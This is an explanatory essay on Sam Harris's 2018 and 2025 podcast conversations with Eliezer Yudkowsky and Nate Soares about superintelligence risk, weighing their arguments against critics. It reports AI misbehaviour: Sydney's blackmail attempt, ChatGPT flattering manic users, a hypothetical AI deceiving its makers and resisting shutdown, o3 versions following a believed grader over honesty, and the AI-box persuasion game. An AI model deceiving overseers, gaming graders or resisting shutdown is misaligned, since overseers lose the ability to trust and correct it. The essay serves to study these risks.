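# Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, "AI: Racing Toward the Brink" (2018), and their 2025 conversation with Nate Soares

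## What were the two conversations, and what do they take for granted?

*AI: Racing Toward the Brink* is a podcast conversation from February 2018 between the writer Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy them. They mainly discuss how such a machine would behave and why its makers might fail to control it. Yudkowsky returned to the podcast in September 2025 with a colleague, Nate Soares, to discuss their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then the guests could point to chatbots in public use, whereas the AI systems discussed in 2018 played board games.

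### The speakers

According to the biography on his podcast's feed, Making Sense (2025), Harris has a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA. He wrote *The End of Faith* and *The Moral Landscape*. He is not an AI researcher, but by 2018 he had been speaking about the subject for three years. In a short essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), he argued that people will probably build machines of superhuman intelligence if they just keep improving computers. He gave a TED talk in 2016. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) reported that he called uncontrolled AI one of the most pressing issues of the time and compared the danger to the one people pose to ants without hating them. In January 2017 Harris sat on a panel, *Superintelligence* (2017), with Elon Musk, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others.

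Yudkowsky calls himself a decision theorist, someone who studies how an agent should choose. He told Harris in 2018 that he had never gone to high school. Around puberty he had a physical collapse that left him without the stamina for a full day of classes, so he taught himself. For two or three years he wrote a blog post a day on how to reason well. The posts were later collected as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. In 2025 he recalled that when he was young, he believed anything very smart would automatically be nice, because humanity had become kinder over history as it became smarter and more powerful. He first had a small doubt about this in 2001, and by about 2003 he thought AI posed a serious problem.

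Soares worked at Microsoft and Google, and became interested in the subject in 2013 after reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He is now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2018, Yudkowsky described MIRI as the original organisation for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Until then MIRI had worked mostly on pure theory, but it was starting to see value in experiments with existing systems. It had enough money, partly because its donors included early cryptocurrency investors, but it needed engineers, and Yudkowsky used the podcast to recruit some. By 2025, MIRI had turned from research to warning the public.

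Harris and Yudkowsky first met in January 2015 at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded the year before. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Yudkowsky on a panel about whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Harris, Yudkowsky and Soares all appear in the group photograph, along with the founders of DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory whose game-playing programs Yudkowsky used as evidence in 2018. Harris said in 2025 that Yudkowsky was among the first people to make him concerned about AI.

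### The two recordings

The first conversation, *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, is episode 116 of Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, then called *Waking Up*. It came out on 6 February 2018, according to its official page, and runs for over two hours. MIRI published the full transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, divided into eight timed parts. Seven cover AI, and the other, which lasts about a quarter of an hour, covers Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, on how large systems can keep doing harm even when nobody inside them is stupid or evil.

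Episode 434, "Can We Survive AI?", appeared on 16 September 2025. It lasts about 1 hour 49 minutes, and the first 36 minutes are free. The only public record of the rest is a list of topics in the show notes on the official page, Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025). The topics include the timeline for superintelligence, why prominent people in technology remain sceptical, how to avoid a catastrophe, and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we have found no sign of alien life). The available transcript of the free part is machine-made and does not identify speakers, so some remarks can only be credited to Yudkowsky and Soares jointly.

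### Intelligence as steering

When Harris asked for a definition of intelligence in 2018, Yudkowsky began by warning about definitions. He said that a few centuries ago, a foolish person asked to define fire would have given a theory, that it was one of the four elements or the release of a substance called phlogiston. A wise person would have described it as the hot, bright, orange stuff that comes out of burning wood. The equivalent observation for intelligence is that humans can fly to the Moon and mice can't, and that the difference seems to have something to do with brains.

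Harris proposed a more abstract definition of intelligence, the ability to meet goals across a range of environments, flexibly rather than by blindly repeating one strategy. Yudkowsky accepted this and made it more precise. He said that to achieve goals is to be "squeezing the measure of possible futures higher in your preference ordering". If we rank every possible outcome from the one an agent likes least to the one it likes most, an agent with no ability may land anywhere in the ranking. A more capable agent lands near the top more reliably, even if it can't choose the exact outcome. Yudkowsky calls this narrowing of the future optimization, and he thinks only natural selection competes with humans in how broadly it optimizes.

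The definition is fairly conventional. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), held the same month, the physicist Max Tegmark defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. But anything at all can be at the top of the ranking, and kindness, wisdom and consciousness play no part in the measure. Someone who accepts the definition has therefore already set aside the view that moral insight is part of intelligence, and anyone who holds that view will need a separate argument for giving it up.

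It also allows a limited forecast. Yudkowsky traced his interest in the subject to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that people can't see past the point at which something smarter than them exists. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He said in 2018 that nobody can predict exactly where AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, will place its next stone, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. But its programmers could still predict that it would win. Similarly, he thinks it reasonable to treat a powerful AI as trying to do something, and to draw conclusions from that, without knowing its moves. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise claim to foresee the endpoint but not the path. The analogy is weaker for an unfamiliar AI, because people dispute what it would be trying to do. Go has a fixed board and an agreed way to win, so everyone knew AlphaGo's goal beforehand.

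Not everyone agrees that today's systems steer at all. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), in which Soares also took part, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt objected to using human words for systems that, in his description, predict the next word and have no objective of their own. "We say what it wants," he said. In both conversations with Harris, the guests assume that a capable enough AI will behave as though it has goals, whatever goes on inside it.

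### Narrow, general and superhuman

A narrow AI does one kind of thing, while a general one can learn to do very many. In 2018 Yudkowsky treated generality as a spectrum with one abrupt step, between chimpanzees and people. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. He thinks the key is the ability to learn things evolution never built in. An AI with comparable breadth is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

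AlphaGo and its successors were the test case at the time, and Yudkowsky admitted he had lost money betting that AlphaGo would not beat the human champion. At the 2018 museum debate, John Giannandrea, then head of Google's AI teams, explained that AlphaGo learned from all the records of human games it could be given, then practised against itself on thousands of computers, and beat the champion Lee Sedol in Korea. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, never saw a human game and played better. Yudkowsky described the next system, AlphaZero. DeepMind had found simpler and more general ways to do what AlphaGo did, and had removed the special code for recognising features of a Go board. The same design could then learn chess, and within a day it had caught up with programs that people had spent years on. Yudkowsky mentioned a dispute over whether its chess opponent had been running at full strength,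 but did not think it mattered much.

How general was this? DeepMind trained the system on Go and then ran the training again for chess, so what carried over was the method of learning. Giannandrea pointed out that Google's Go program could not play tic-tac-toe unless someone programmed it to, whereas a child who learns chess can manage both. He saw no sign that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky's own claim was modest here: AlphaZero was not general as humans are, only a step in that direction. (He leaned on it harder as evidence of how fast machines can improve.)

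Harris told Yudkowsky that "human-level" AI, which people often imagine as the next step, had always struck him as a mirage. The calculator in his phone is already superhuman at arithmetic, so any general AI that includes a calculator will be too, and the same will go for memory, recognising faces and whatever else engineers have put into it. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI exactly level with people across a wide range of skills was an "impossible mirage". He could picture an AI clearly behind us, as all of them were in 2018, and an AI clearly ahead. Chimpanzees may be better than humans at fishing ants out of a nest with a stick, he said, but little in the world economy depends on it. Humans might one day contribute about as much to an economy run by machines as chimpanzees do to ours.

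The chatbots of 2025 supported what the two men had said about unevenness. Harris remarked that the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a person, had mattered for about five seconds. Chatbots gave themselves away by writing better than people do, and by making mistakes no person would make. His guests pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet could still fail a reworded riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on his own son. The models answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even though the riddle had just said the mother was in the car crash. So we shouldn't expect machines to match people at everything at once, but this doesn't tell us how long the unevenness will last.

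Superintelligence is far ahead of us on this scale. Soares defined it in 2026 as AI better than the best humans at every mental task, and added that it did not yet exist. Schmidt, on the same stage, defined it as AI that can do more than the sum of what humans can do, which is much more demanding. Giannandrea argued in 2018 that billions of cooperating people are far more powerful than any single AGI, and a machine could meet Soares's definition without surpassing all of them together. Soares answers that one could run a million copies in a data centre, each working much faster than a person.

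Harris and Yudkowsky also assume that a mind doesn't need a biological brain. Harris takes the brain itself as proof that matter can be intelligent, and in 2018 he suspected that many doubters secretly believed otherwise. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accuse them of that. He thought most sceptical AI researchers would deny it, with some justification. He attributed their doubts to daily experience, because people who work hard for a month to make a program draw digits find it hard to imagine one that simply looks at things and figures them out.

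### Alignment, and three things to want from a superintelligence

Yudkowsky took the word "alignment" from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and in 2018 he described an aligned AI as "an AI where you can say what it's trying to do". The aim could be narrow, such as curing Alzheimer's disease without wrecking the rest of the world, or ambitious, such as spreading a happy civilisation across galaxies. He began to say that the moral side of the problem was less important than the technical side, but immediately corrected himself and said it was less difficult.

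The 2025 guests kept the idea and put it in terms of steering. The builder of a chess program defines which positions count as a win, and the program steers the board toward them. Alignment is the same power over where an AI steers the world. For today's chatbots, the word means only that the output is roughly what the programmers had in mind, so an aligned chatbot can still be bad. A chatbot that talks people into suicide is a failure of alignment only if its makers never wanted that. If they did, alignment has succeeded and the failure is one of niceness.

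Harris had something warmer in mind, a superintelligence that always tries to serve human flourishing and always accepts correction. His guests replied that this ran together goals that engineers would have to pursue separately, and they distinguished three:

- a superintelligence that does what you order, in the way you expected, with no surprising side effects;
- one that runs the galaxy on benevolent principles, without any particular people having to be in charge;
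- one that has a good life of its own, enjoys itself, cares about other superintelligences and is a good citizen of the galaxy.

Harris was not sure he would sign up for the last. The guests said they would love to have the problem of choosing. They thought nobody was close to pointing an AI in any direction that would still hold once it became superintelligent. This is why neither conversation spends long on whose values a machine should have, a question that many other discussions of AI begin with.

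### Two doubters

Harris organised much of the 2018 talk around two earlier guests who had told him not to worry about AI. The physicist David Deutsch thinks of intelligent machines as our descendants, who may differ from us as teenagers differ from their parents but will inherit our values and improve on them. Harris noted that Deutsch accepts that people could build a machine that destroyed them, though Deutsch thinks they would have to be incredibly stupid to do it. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who hosted both museum debates, said he would unplug the AI or shoot it if it made trouble.

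Yudkowsky thought that people who respect intelligence readily believe a smart machine would be powerful, but can't see why it would want anything foolish or harmful. People who think of computers as lifeless things that do as they are told had the opposite instinct. They found it natural that a machine would pursue a pointless goal forever, but doubted that it could become powerful. He needed each group to give up its objection. As a young man, he had held a view close to Deutsch's.

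The conversation also touched on "mindcrime", a term Yudkowsky rejected as terrible. The worry is that an AI trying to predict people might model them in such detail that the models become conscious and can suffer, without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky hoped that researchers would understand an AI's workings well enough to judge this unlikely, but conceded that this was a high bar.

There is little evidence of how the 2018 episode affected its listeners. One wrote on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, that hearing the whole interview that year had made them take the danger far more seriously. They now planned to devote their career to it. They wanted to share the recording with friends, but by then less than half of it was free, and they found the transcript much less engaging.

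## Why would a very intelligent machine not want what its makers want?

Yudkowsky argues that a machine could be brilliant and still pursue something worthless, and that today's methods will probably produce such a machine. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and David Deutsch accepts only the first.

### The paperclip story as Yudkowsky meant it

The best-known illustration of the worry is an AI that runs a paperclip factory, takes over the universe and turns it all into paperclips. In the 2018 transcript from MIRI, Yudkowsky complained that this popular version gets the story wrong. He objected that the first general AI will come from a laboratory that set out to build one, just as the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap, and that the people in that laboratory will not be dumb enough to ask for paperclips.

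The original paperclip story came out of an argument on a mailing list. Yudkowsky believes he was the first to say "paperclips", but said it might have been Nick Bostrom. Someone had written that people have no business constraining minds smarter than their own, and that such minds would surely create something worthwhile, even if we can't guess what. Yudkowsky sympathised but thought this was factually wrong. He thought that if someone took a random AI and made it much more powerful, it might end up with a "randomly rolled" utility function (the rule an agent uses to rank outcomes). The outcome it ranked highest might be a universe full of tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips. The makers would have tried to give the AI some other goal and failed, because it is technically hard to get a goal into a machine, keep it there and have the machine act on it in the real world.

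"Paperclips" stands for anything that is worthless even on a very generous view of what might have value. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could create things of great worth that we wouldn't understand, but he doesn't think paperclips would turn out to be valuable however long we studied them.

### Could a brilliant mind have a pointless goal?

According to the orthogonality thesis, a name Yudkowsky credited to Bostrom, a mind can have any amount of intelligence together with almost any goal that it is possible to pursue, so a very intelligent machine might not want what its makers want. Two lines are orthogonal when they meet at right angles, so that moving along one doesn't change your position on the other. Yudkowsky added that a mind could keep pursuing a pointless goal without having a defect, a blind spot about itself or a peculiar design.

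Yudkowsky asked Harris to imagine Omega, a being from another dimension who appears in philosophical thought experiments. Omega promises our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would become very good at making paperclips. We would still grow food, because we would need to eat to keep making them, and we would still do research, because it might lead to better ways of making them. If we spread across galaxies, we would also see the need to defend ourselves against hostile aliens. We could plan all this without valuing paperclips themselves, so Yudkowsky argued that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well as a civilisation that wanted the payment.

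The Omega example is a good argument against the idea that a pointless goal must make an agent stupid. It gives less reason to think a mind would keep such a goal after thinking about it, because the people Omega pays still care about other things.

Harris suggested a simpler example, in which the most intelligent person on Earth has an evil brother, a psychopath who is even more intelligent. Yudkowsky doubted that this would persuade anyone who suspects that intelligence and good values go together, because they would ask whether the psychopath has a brain defect that a pill could fix. He also had a reservation about Bostrom's word "orthogonality", because intelligence and values are not independent in humans, who may well change what they value as they become smarter. He claimed only that minds in which the two are independent are possible, and that a paperclip maximizer is one of them.

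Harris granted that a system could have a goal so strange that no increase in intelligence would give it values we would recognise as good. He granted this even though he thinks David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" is specious. Hume held that no list of facts yields a conclusion about what anyone ought to do unless the premises already include an "ought". For example, the fact that it is cloudy implies that I shouldn't go for a walk only if I already believe that people shouldn't walk when it's cloudy. Harris instead sees morality as navigation through a space of possible experiences, in which every real moral concern comes down to facts about what happens to conscious creatures.

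Yudkowsky explained why someone can hold both views. How many paperclips a plan would produce, and which plan would produce a very large number, are questions of fact. A system that keeps working out the answers and acting on them is already a paperclip maximizer, and it doesn't need any moral beliefs, mistaken or not. Harris replied that people also act on the answers to factual questions. Yudkowsky answered that human minds happen to be built so that facts about happiness and suffering can lead us to act or speak, while only facts about paperclips would lead a maximizer to act. Harris agreed. So even if there are moral facts and a superintelligence knows all of them, its makers still have to build it to act on them.

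In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that an AI could escape human control relies on general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. In the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, the word means only skill at finding means to a given end. We need another reason to think a machine with only that skill would surpass us, and a machine with general intelligence might reconsider a goal such as making paperclips and give it up.

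Yudkowsky's 2018 remarks contain part of a reply. He told Harris that definitions can't settle what a machine will do. Someone who insists that a sufficiently advanced AI is nice by definition may watch one build a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star that captures its energy) and conclude that it wasn't really intelligent, but the machine will still be building Dyson spheres. A paperclip maximizer could also examine its own goal, but it would presumably judge any goal by how many paperclips it would produce. I don't think Müller and Cannon show that such a machine is impossible, but they leave open whether the methods that produce general ability also tend to produce minds that revise their goals, as people do.

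### Two strawberries on a plate

The fact that a mind could have any goal doesn't tell us which goals real AIs will have. On this question, Yudkowsky began with the task of making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and putting them on a plate without destroying the world. The task is clearly physically possible, but nobody knows how to do it, so the AI would have to invent new biotechnology. It also raises no deep moral question. Yet he thought that getting a very powerful AI to do this and nothing worse was 90% of the work of alignment, "if not 99%".

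An AI that cares only about getting the strawberries onto the plate has reason to make success as certain as possible. It might build other superintelligences to help, stop anyone from switching it off, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries. Yudkowsky called these problems the tip of the iceberg. The deeper problem is how to get a sufficiently advanced AI to aim at any chosen thing at all. When Harris raised Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, Yudkowsky dismissed them because a clever English sentence doesn't help if nobody can make the machine care about it. He thought the problem was solvable in principle. Someone who knew enough could build any kind of mind, he said, even one whose only fault was believing that 51 is prime. But he feared that learning how would take longer than building a machine nobody understood.

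Quintin Pope criticized the choice of task in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope, then a doctoral student working on language models, was answering another podcast on which Yudkowsky had made similar arguments. He pointed out that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating a strawberry. He added that a technique that could instil any goal equally well would also be good at making paperclip maximizers, which nobody should want. He argued that a network acquires a tendency roughly in proportion to the examples of it in the training data, which contains almost no examples of strawberry duplication and a great many of people acting on human values. He would therefore train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions and avoiding disruption, and then direct it to duplicate the strawberry.

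On this view, the broad, human goal is easier to instil. That is plausible for behaviour people can demonstrate. Yudkowsky doubts the goal will last once the AI is doing things no example covers, mainly because of what happened with evolution.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky told Harris in 2018 that natural selection resembles gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers so that its output scores better. In evolution the score is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, counting those its relatives carry. Selection for this one measure eventually produced a general intelligence, but people have hundreds of smaller goals rather than the goal of genetic fitness. Harris, who had first heard the comparison from Soares, mentioned mathematics, music and the pleasure of writing good fiction. Yudkowsky expected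 that if developers used any current method to optimise an AI for one thing until it became generally intelligent, it wouldn't have that thing as its explicit goal.

The 2025 book makes the comparison with evolution in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* recounts the chapter's argument that evolution shaped us purely for reproduction, yet we don't mind wearing condoms. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* gives a more extreme example, in which someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build a thing that promotes your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Anyone who truly wanted genetic fitness would find this a wonderful offer.

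Pope thinks we can learn roughly nothing from the comparison about how hard alignment is. A genome corresponds to an AI's training code, because each sets up a learner. The connections in a person's brain correspond to the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Evolution adjusts genomes, so it can't directly correct what someone has come to value, and every child has to learn afresh. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights directly.

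Yudkowsky often uses ice cream as an example of a taste that evolution didn't specifically select for. Our taste buds evolved on foods like honey and gazelle, but ice cream suits them better than either. Pope argues instead that evolution built learners that find sugar, fat and salt rewarding, and that modern people learn to like ice cream by eating it and getting that reward. Because these people are new learners with new experiences, he thinks they can't show how a single trained system will behave when its circumstances change. The only lesson he draws is that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned scoring systems whose exact workings they don't know.

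He also argues that evolution couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI will have a concept of human values. This is less convincing, because our ancestors did understand children and grandchildren. A desire to have as many as possible would have worked nearly as well as a desire for fitness, yet most people don't arrange their lives to do that.

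His point about genomes and brains does more damage. Evolution remains a real case in which strong selection for one thing produced minds that want others, which is enough to take the possibility seriously. It is poor evidence of how likely this is when engineers choose the data and adjust the learned mind directly. *Selective breeding* proposes a closer comparison, with animal breeding, where someone has a purpose in mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the whole book relies on parables and analogies where it should have evidence. (The three have a stake in the argument: critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world.)

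### Grown, not crafted

By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could use real AI systems as examples. They told Harris on Making Sense that engineers grow a modern AI more than they craft it, and gave a rough account of the process.

Developers start with an enormous collection of numbers, often hundreds of billions, set more or less at random. The computer combines them by simple arithmetic to give a probability for each possible next word. The developers then feed in text, such as a story that begins "once upon a time". At first the network rates "once" no higher than thousands of other words. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each number would make "once" more or less probable, then moves each number a little in the direction that makes it more probable. It does the same for "upon", and so on through a large part of the text on the internet. By the end the AI can talk, although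 nobody wrote a module for fairy tales. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusted the numbers, but not what the numbers mean.

Later stages train the network to solve puzzles or to give answers that people rate highly. When Harris asked how anyone corrects a chatbot like Grok, which had presented itself as a Nazi, the guests said that developers can't find and delete a faulty line of code, so they add examples that make the offending words less likely. Sydney, an early chatbot that Microsoft based on OpenAI's technology, declared its love for a reporter, tried to break up his marriage and attempted blackmail. Nobody at either company had programmed it to blackmail reporters, so there was no setting to switch off. The guests also described ChatGPT telling users with signs of mania that they were chosen ones with revolutionary ideas, although OpenAI had instructed it to stop flattering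 people.

These cases show that developers don't fully control what they get, but not that a machine has a lasting aim of its own. A chatbot that acts like a jealous lover may only be continuing a familiar kind of story.

### Would an AI inherit our values?

If chatbots do take their behaviour from human stories, that gives some support to Deutsch's expectation that AIs will inherit our values. In 2018 the most impressive AI had learned Go without seeing a human game, so it had little to inherit from us. Language models learn from an immense amount of human writing, and Pope argues that this makes them more like us than one would expect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what an average person would, he would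 probably pick Claude, though he thinks it would be close. He is still very worried about future models.

Yudkowsky's point about facts and motives also implies that a model can learn from our writing what people value without coming to value it. In the 2023 podcast he guessed that an AI trained hard to predict people might come to like tiny things that technically count as human and are much easier to predict than we are, though he called this guess very unreliable. Pope answered that these models predict text without wanting to, just as water runs downhill without wanting to. He thinks training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. Yudkowsky largely agrees, but they disagree about whether the goals it does acquire will be good enough for us.

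The question is still open. Speaking to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the book's critics, disagreed about how much we can infer about later AIs from the apparent niceness of current ones.

### Passing the examination

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares told Harris that an AI's good behaviour may not reveal its motives. They said companies might soon boast of models that acted well under observation and gave the right answers on ethics tests. Imperial China, they said, promoted officials who could write convincing essays on Confucian ethics. This selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, but did not reliably select people who lived by Confucius's teachings. A capable enough AI could pass an ethics test in the same way, whatever its real motives.

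This is hard to check, because a well-behaved model and one that only seeks a high score act the same whenever the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In both cases, a model that serves its developers should do what it believes the leadership prefers, while one that seeks a high score should do what it believes the grader rewards.

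They could not simply put these preferences in the prompt, because models may recognise that as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning (training by reward), without safety training. In one task, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and had to break it to finish the job. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations involving harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded also came to influence its behavior more, on average, during training.

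On an ethics test whose grader rewarded honesty, the late version would have kept its promise about nine times in ten. This strongly supports the guests' point about examinations, at least for models without safety training. The tests mostly concerned coding, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. The method also can't show why a model follows the grader. It may care about the score itself, or it may want good marks as a way to get something else.

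The result fits poorly with both Pope's argument and the evolution analogy, which suggest that a system won't come to want the thing its training scores. These models pursued the score more as training went on. But the score was not what the developers wanted, and when the two conflicted, the late version often chose the score.

### How hard is alignment?

If good marks prove so little, it matters whether people can judge an AI's work for themselves. In October 2023 Pope debated Liron Shapira, who shares most of Yudkowsky's views. Pope said that human demonstrations and human ratings of AI answers had basically solved alignment, in the sense that engineers have solved car suspension. A 1960s design wouldn't suit a modern high-performance car, but engineers know how to keep improving it. Shapira replied in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* that people can easily reject an answer that supports Hitler,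 but can't easily tell whether to reject a string of DNA that an AI recommends putting into an organism. Pope didn't expect AIs to get so far ahead of their supervisors. He thought they become good at something only through data that separates good work from bad, and that people can at least partly interpret that data.

"Scalable oversight" is researchers' term for the attempt to supervise work that people couldn't check unaided. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated it for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, who had worked at several AI laboratories. They began by taking turns to state beliefs, while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to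 *Transcript* (2026), published by gustaf.

Paul Christiano, who invented training on human ratings while at OpenAI and recently joined its board, is less confident than Pope was. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

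## Could people keep such a machine in a box or switch it off?

Even if an AI has picked up a goal nobody wanted, its makers could try to confine it and switch it off when it misbehaves. Neil deGrasse Tyson told Harris he would unplug a troublesome AI or shoot it. Harris partly shared this view and raised it with Yudkowsky in 2018. Harris thought anyone building a machine that might become superintelligent should keep it off the internet and away from financial markets and bank records. Yudkowsky replied that this would not protect them from something significantly smarter than they were.

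In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky complained that Tyson had not asked what he himself would do if he were in the box and a less intelligent person were outside with a gun. Tyson wouldn't demand money and an internet connection, because the person outside would just laugh and shoot. If he understood that person, he would avoid giving them any reason to fire. An off switch therefore protects people only if they realise they should use it, and a clever enough machine might have a reason to keep them from realising this.

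### Staying switched on to fetch the coffee

A very intelligent machine told only to bring you coffee has a reason to stop you switching it off, because it can't bring coffee when it's off. Yudkowsky explained this with Stuart Russell's line that you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. Harris had just made the same point about an AI whose goal is to cure Alzheimer's disease.

The example came up again in 2025, when Harris described people who say that an AI has no reason to care about its survival because it isn't a "murderous primate" shaped by natural selection. His guests on Making Sense asked him to imagine a robot that has to cross a busy road to get the coffee. If it steps in front of a bus, nobody gets any coffee, and the robot can work this out without a survival instinct.

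When Harris asked in 2018 why it wasn't pure anthropomorphism to expect a machine to manipulate and deceive people, Yudkowsky answered with the general claim of instrumental convergence, which is that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. His examples were making paperclips, building giant diamonds, putting out all the stars, and keeping them burning as long as possible. An agent with any of these goals would want to use energy efficiently. So if we landed on an alien planet and found an enormous machine containing what looked like superconductors, we could guess that something intelligent had designed it, even if we didn't know what it was for.

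He said deception is also useful for many different goals. He compared the machine to a conman who wants only money. The conman gets no pleasure from your false beliefs, but he will deceive you if that gets him your money. Likewise, an AI that cares only about paperclips has no built-in wish to deceive anyone, but its makers would give it more resources if they thought it cared about human happiness.

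Yudkowsky thought many AI researchers missed this because they couldn't imagine who would put in the work to make a program good at deception. He worried that an AI able to figure things out for itself would also figure out how people think, and could then deceive them without being taught to.

None of this requires the machine to feel anything. When Tyson hosted the American Museum of Natural History's debate that same month, he doubted that a smart enough computer would become conscious, since nobody understands consciousness in people. Max Tegmark replied that whether a machine is conscious need not affect how it treats us. When an audience member later asked about machines with emotions, Tegmark pointed out that you wouldn't want a heat-seeking missile chasing you, even though it has no emotions.

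The argument shows that staying on, and sometimes hiding its aims, would help an AI with almost any goal. Whether a particular AI would act on this depends on how far ahead it plans and what else it cares about. Yudkowsky said that the coffee example assumes the machine's only instruction was to bring the coffee. The danger therefore depends on whether he is right that nobody yet knows how to choose a powerful AI's goals.

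### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse being clever with wanting things. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that humans combine intelligence with a wish to dominate because they evolved by competing with one another, and that engineers could build an intelligent machine without that wish. Pinker (2026) still rejects these fears in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, where he mocks the "AI 2027" scenario, in which a superintelligence waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, brings the world great prosperity, and later kills everyone because people have become an impediment.

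Yudkowsky can accept nearly all of Pinker's 2018 argument. Its claim that goals are separate from intelligence is close to his own orthogonality thesis, and the coffee robot and the paperclip maximizer would seek power only as a means to their goals, as a conman seeks to be believed. Pinker gives a good reason not to expect machines to be as jealous and ambitious as primates, but a machine could still resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task.

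Pinker also argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If so, a machine in a box could not discover everything about its guards just by thinking. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He added that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

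This is a good answer to the idea that a machine's intelligence is just a bundle of separate skills, but a weaker one to the point about observation. Still, a language model has something to start from, because its training data includes an immense amount of writing about how people think and what persuades them.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky told Harris about a man on a mailing list who had said he could always just refuse to let an AI out of its box. Yudkowsky invited him to a text chat in which Yudkowsky would play the AI and the man would play the gatekeeper, and offered to pay him $10 if he had not let the AI out after a couple of hours. The man later sent a digitally signed email that said, "I let Eliezer out of the box."

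The person who ran the mailing list still couldn't think of anything that even a superintelligence could say to make him open the box. Yudkowsky offered him the same game for $20, and he too sent a signed message saying that he had let the AI out.

On his website, Yudkowsky names the two gatekeepers as Nathan Russell, who played in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played that July. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. Under these, the AI player may promise anything within the story but can't offer money or other benefits in the real world. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to let the AI out. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the agreed time is up, but can refuse to let the AI out for a bad reason or no reason, and can drop out of character.

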